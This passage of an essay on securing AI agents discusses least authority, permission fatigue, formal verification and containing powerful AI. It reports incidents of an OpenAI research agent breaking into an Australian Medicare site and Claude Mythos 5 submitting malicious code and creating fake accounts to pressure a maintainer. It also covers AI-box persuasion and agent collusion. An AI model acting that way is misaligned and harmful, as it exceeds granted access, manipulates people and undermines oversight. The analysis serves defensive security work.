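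Silverlock says that the people who set policy may also grant agents too much access to avoid support tickets, and proposes adjusting permissions based on records of past runs. The system suggests removing a permission that goes unused through many successful runs, and may suggest adding one when repeated refusals coincide with failed work. A person reviews each suggestion, and any change applies only to later tasks. The review matters because an unused permission may be needed in a rare emergency, and an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine.

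A grant can also last too long. Bucci uses the term "ghost execution" for an agent that keeps acting with valid credentials after its job is over. If Alice's agent books her trip on Monday with a token that lasts until Friday, it can make another booking on Wednesday, and the hotel's software will accept it because the token is still valid.

Software can ask the user when the need arises instead of guessing in advance, but people don't read such requests very carefully. In another study of Android, from 2012, Felt and colleagues found that 17 percent of participants paid attention to permissions while installing an app. Only 3 percent of online respondents could answer all three questions about what the permissions meant.

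Better design can help people heed warnings. Devdatta Akhawe and Felt studied more than 25 million browser warnings in 2013. When a website couldn't prove its identity, Chrome users ignored the warning about 70 percent of the time, and Firefox users 33 percent. Firefox's warning looked different and took more clicks to get past, but the two browsers' users may also have differed.

Anthropic reported in 2026 that people using Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93 percent of permission requests. A careful person would also approve most requests from an agent that mostly asks for sensible things, so this figure doesn't show that people weren't reading them. A better test would insert harmful requests and measure how often people catch them. Staying attentive is hard when harmful requests are rare. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and Alice answers 50 a day, she'll see a harmful one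 about every 20 days.

Many users stop answering requests altogether. In another 2026 study, Anthropic found that newer users let Claude Code run without asking for approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so some had apparently switched from approving each step to watching the agent work. Bucci considers it rational for users who get too many requests to stop them by granting broad authority, and recommends matching the checks on each action to its consequences. Alice could then let her agent search for hotels freely and approve only the payment herself.

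### What the seL4 proof covers

Even if Alice grants exactly the right authority, she depends on software to enforce it. The strongest evidence that such software can be trustworthy comes from seL4, the capability-based kernel that Miller named as a working example. A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls memory and decides which program runs.

In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a proof that seL4's C code does only what a precise specification allows. A proof-checking program confirmed every step. Later work extended the proof to the machine code on some processors and showed that a program can change only what its capabilities let it change.

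The proof covers only 8,700 lines of C, but it took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). That is about 23 lines of proof and half a working day for each line of code. At the same rate, a proof for the roughly 40 million lines of the Linux kernel would take about 92,000 person-years.

The proof also depends on parts of the system outside the C code. It assumes that the processor works as its manual describes, that the startup code and some handwritten low-level code are correct, and that no device bypasses the kernel to write to memory. It doesn't rule out leaks through timing. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a weakness in most modern processors that lets a program work out another program's secrets from small differences in timing. Secrets can leak this way even when the kernel meets its specification.

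The seL4 kernel will enforce a bad grant as reliably as a good one. If the program that sets up the system gives an agent a capability to the whole disk, the kernel will let the agent use it.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

AI now does much of the work that made such proofs expensive. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude, in a collaboration with the verification company Theorem, had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that people had missed for years.

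The work started from fuzz tests, which feed a library large numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. A test can try only some of the inputs, while a proof can cover all of them up to a set size. The result is much broader than the seL4 proof in the amount of software it covers, but it establishes less about each piece:

| | seL4 | The 123 libraries |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the proof | People, over about 20 person-years | Claude |
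| Length of the proof | 200,000 lines | 180 million lines |
| What it establishes | The code does only what its specification allows | The test program ends normally, with no crash, memory error or failed check |
| Main limits | Correct hardware, startup code and some low-level code | 239 test entry points, inputs under 64 MB, and a model of one processor design and of Linux |

*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the length of Claude's proofs, and *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes their limits. A library that turned every photograph into a grey square could pass, as long as it didn't crash. Still, attackers often take over programs through memory errors, so ruling them out removes a serious danger.

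The processor design in the model was RISC-V, which is simpler than the x86 design found in most servers. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a proof covering everything one x86 program does when it runs under Linux. Zellic and V12, which also used AI models, believe it is the first of its kind. Like Anthropic and Theorem, they worked on the compiled program, so the result doesn't depend on the compiler being free of bugs.

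Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that AI suits proof writing even though models make mistakes, because a small proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again. He expected the hard part to become the specification, the statement of what the software should do.

A checker can't establish whether that statement is what people wanted. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used AI agents to examine a benchmark for verified programming and found arguable errors in 80 of its 161 specifications, all of which the benchmark's creators had accepted. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work at a company that sells verification, agree in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved to getting the specification right.

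Alice's $500 travel budget, which ten valid $200 tokens could exceed, shows how easily this happens. Here are two ways to specify it, where p₁, p₂ and so on are the payments her agents make:

each pᵢ ≤ 500

p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ ≤ 500

A checker would accept a proof that a system honouring all ten tokens satisfies the first formula, but only the second formula protects her budget.

### Does AI favour the attacker?

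AI has also made it much easier to attack software. Anthropic tested two of its models on flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had already fixed. Claude Opus 4.6 turned them into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts. The newer model, Mythos Preview, did so 181 times.

The number of known flaws has also risen sharply. The technology site Clubic reported in November 2026 that people had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities by the middle of that month, over twice the total for 2025. The security company VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers were exploiting stayed at about 1.4 percent, so the number of exploited flaws roughly doubled, to about 1,400.

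Defenders found many of these flaws, but that helps only if somebody fixes them. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public record of the flaws Claude has found and acknowledges that the volunteers who maintain open-source software are receiving a growing number of reports. VulnCheck counted 217 fixed flaws in that record and another 4,866 reported to maintainers, according to figures Infosecurity Magazine published in November. Until the maintainers catch up, a better search tool probably helps attackers more than defenders.

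Galois, another verification company, argues in *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* that defenders should prove that flaws are absent instead of racing to fix them. An attacker ordinarily has the advantage of needing only one flaw, while a defender has to find them all. A proof removes that advantage for the flaws it covers, however many attackers search for them.

This suggests that AI will favour attackers against the huge amount of old code that nobody has verified, including smart contracts that nobody can change. It may well favour defenders where a small, stable program enforces the limits, because they can verify the program once and use it everywhere. Capability systems are well suited to this because they concentrate enforcement in a kernel or a compiler, but most agents today run on ordinary operating systems and connect to ordinary websites.

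### The breach of a Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and messages that the government released. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency.

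The agent then used a flaw in the Medicare site to read some internal program files and settings and to create a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or passwords, and SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes the prime minister saying much the same. OpenAI identified the breach in August and notified the agency responsible for Medicare on 10 September. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized for the access, which happened during internal training and evaluation, and for how it had responded.

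The harm required access to the server's internal files, although the research needed only published statistics. A list of approved websites wouldn't have prevented it, even though this looks like an easy case for least authority. Any sensible list for research into Australian medical spending would include the Medicare site, and the agent got in through its public page.

OpenAI could have given the agent narrower access, such as a forwarder that takes a report's name and a date range and returns the report. It could also have given the agent saved copies of sources and no internet connection. Either way, OpenAI would have had to predict which sources the agent would want, which is difficult for an open-ended research task.

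The server had too much authority as well. To publish statistics, it needed only to read the tables it published, but it could also read internal settings and create files, so anyone who took control of it could do the same. If it had held only a read-only capability to those tables, the flaw would have exposed only public data, provided the system enforcing that limit was sound. That limit would have helped against every visitor, including those whose software Australia does not control.

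### A test that reached a real software project

In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. It reported that during a test in July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted.

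According to Anthropic's own assessment, the test ran with internet access and without the model's safeguards against cyberattacks. The harm depended on the internet access. A simulated project on a closed network could probably have tested much the same skills, and the code would have reached nobody outside. When the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. This is strong evidence for putting limits outside the model, as Silverlock recommends, instead of relying on the prompt.

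Once the agent was online, however, the project's access controls had little left to block. Open-source projects commonly let strangers propose changes, but only a maintainer can accept them. The agent lacked that permission, so it tried to persuade the maintainer to accept its code, which would have made the maintainer the confused deputy if it had worked.

### Can many agents keep a powerful one in check?

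In *Gaming the Future* (2022), Miller, Allison Duettmann and Christine Peterson argue that secure boundaries can contain a single agent and also help a whole society live with AI systems more capable than people.

The argument starts from how civilization already works. People depend on companies, governments and experts that can do things no individual can, and that don't share all of their goals. A patient can't fully judge a surgeon's work but can get a second opinion, choose another hospital, or refuse the operation. When rules prevent theft and force, cooperation is the main way to get what someone else has, and people don't first have to agree on what is good. If AI systems join under the same rules, people can benefit from the systems' abilities without having to give any of them perfect values.

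On this view, computers that are easy to break into are among the most urgent dangers, because an AI that can take what it wants doesn't need to trade. Miller and his co-authors also want power divided among many systems. A single AI in charge of everything would have to be right from the start, but if one of many fails, others can expose it, compete with it or take over its work.

Miller gave another reason in the 2019 interview that Agoric published. Supporters of central planning in the 1940s and 1950s expected computers to let planners run an economy, but he thought they were unfairly comparing planners with computers to a market without them. Once everyone in the market has computers too, the planner has far more to keep track of. The same reasoning applies to fears of a single dominant AI. It would face people with capable AI systems of their own, although those fears often assume people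 working alone.

Critics reply that a very capable agent doesn't have to break the rules, because it might persuade people to give it the authority it lacks. In 2002 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky began a series of experiments in which he played an AI confined to a text conversation and another person played a guard who could let it out. In three of the five games he described, the guards let him out, though they had agreed to play because they thought they could refuse. He kept the conversations secret, so outsiders can't judge what persuaded the guards, and five games are weak evidence. But secure software can't stop people from choosing to give away a capability they hold.

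Competing agents might also cooperate against everyone else. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems could make reliable agreements by examining each other's code. People couldn't follow that code well enough to take part, so twenty such systems might cooperate among themselves and leave humanity out.

Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that even simple pricing programs can learn to collude. In a simulated market, the programs kept prices above the competitive level without communicating, and punished a rival that cut its price. Sara Fish and colleagues later found that language models also set high prices. Repeated dealings can make collusion worthwhile for the same reason they made honesty worthwhile in Axelrod's tournaments.

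Drexler, Miller's co-author in 1988, argued in *Applying superintelligence without collusion* (2022) that people can make collusion hard to sustain by using systems with different training and goals, limiting what they can tell each other, and rewarding those that find faults in the others' work. A conspiracy among many different systems fails if one of them exposes it. The argument is plausible for a panel of AI systems that one organization sets up to check a design. It is less reassuring in an open market, where the agents' owners choose how to train them and may profit from the high prices.

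The third possibility is that AI systems outbid people, which requires neither persuasion nor conspiracy. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that economies and governments have served people reasonably well partly because they depended on people's work, taxes and consent. If AI supplies the work more cheaply, people could lose influence without anyone violating their rights.

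Property rights would protect someone who owns a house or shares in an AI company. They would do much less for someone who rents a flat and lives on wages if an AI business can pay more for the land and do the job for less. In Drexler and Miller's market for computer storage, the system evicted any object that couldn't pay its rent. People can vote for taxes and public support to avoid being priced out in the same way, but secure boundaries don't provide those protections.

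The two sides differ partly over how evenly AI abilities will be spread. Miller's reply to the central planners was that their advantage would disappear once everyone had the same technology. An AI far ahead of all the others would keep that advantage, and the others might not recognize what it was doing. If abilities are evenly spread, agents can check each other more easily, but the tenant can still lose the flat to any of them.
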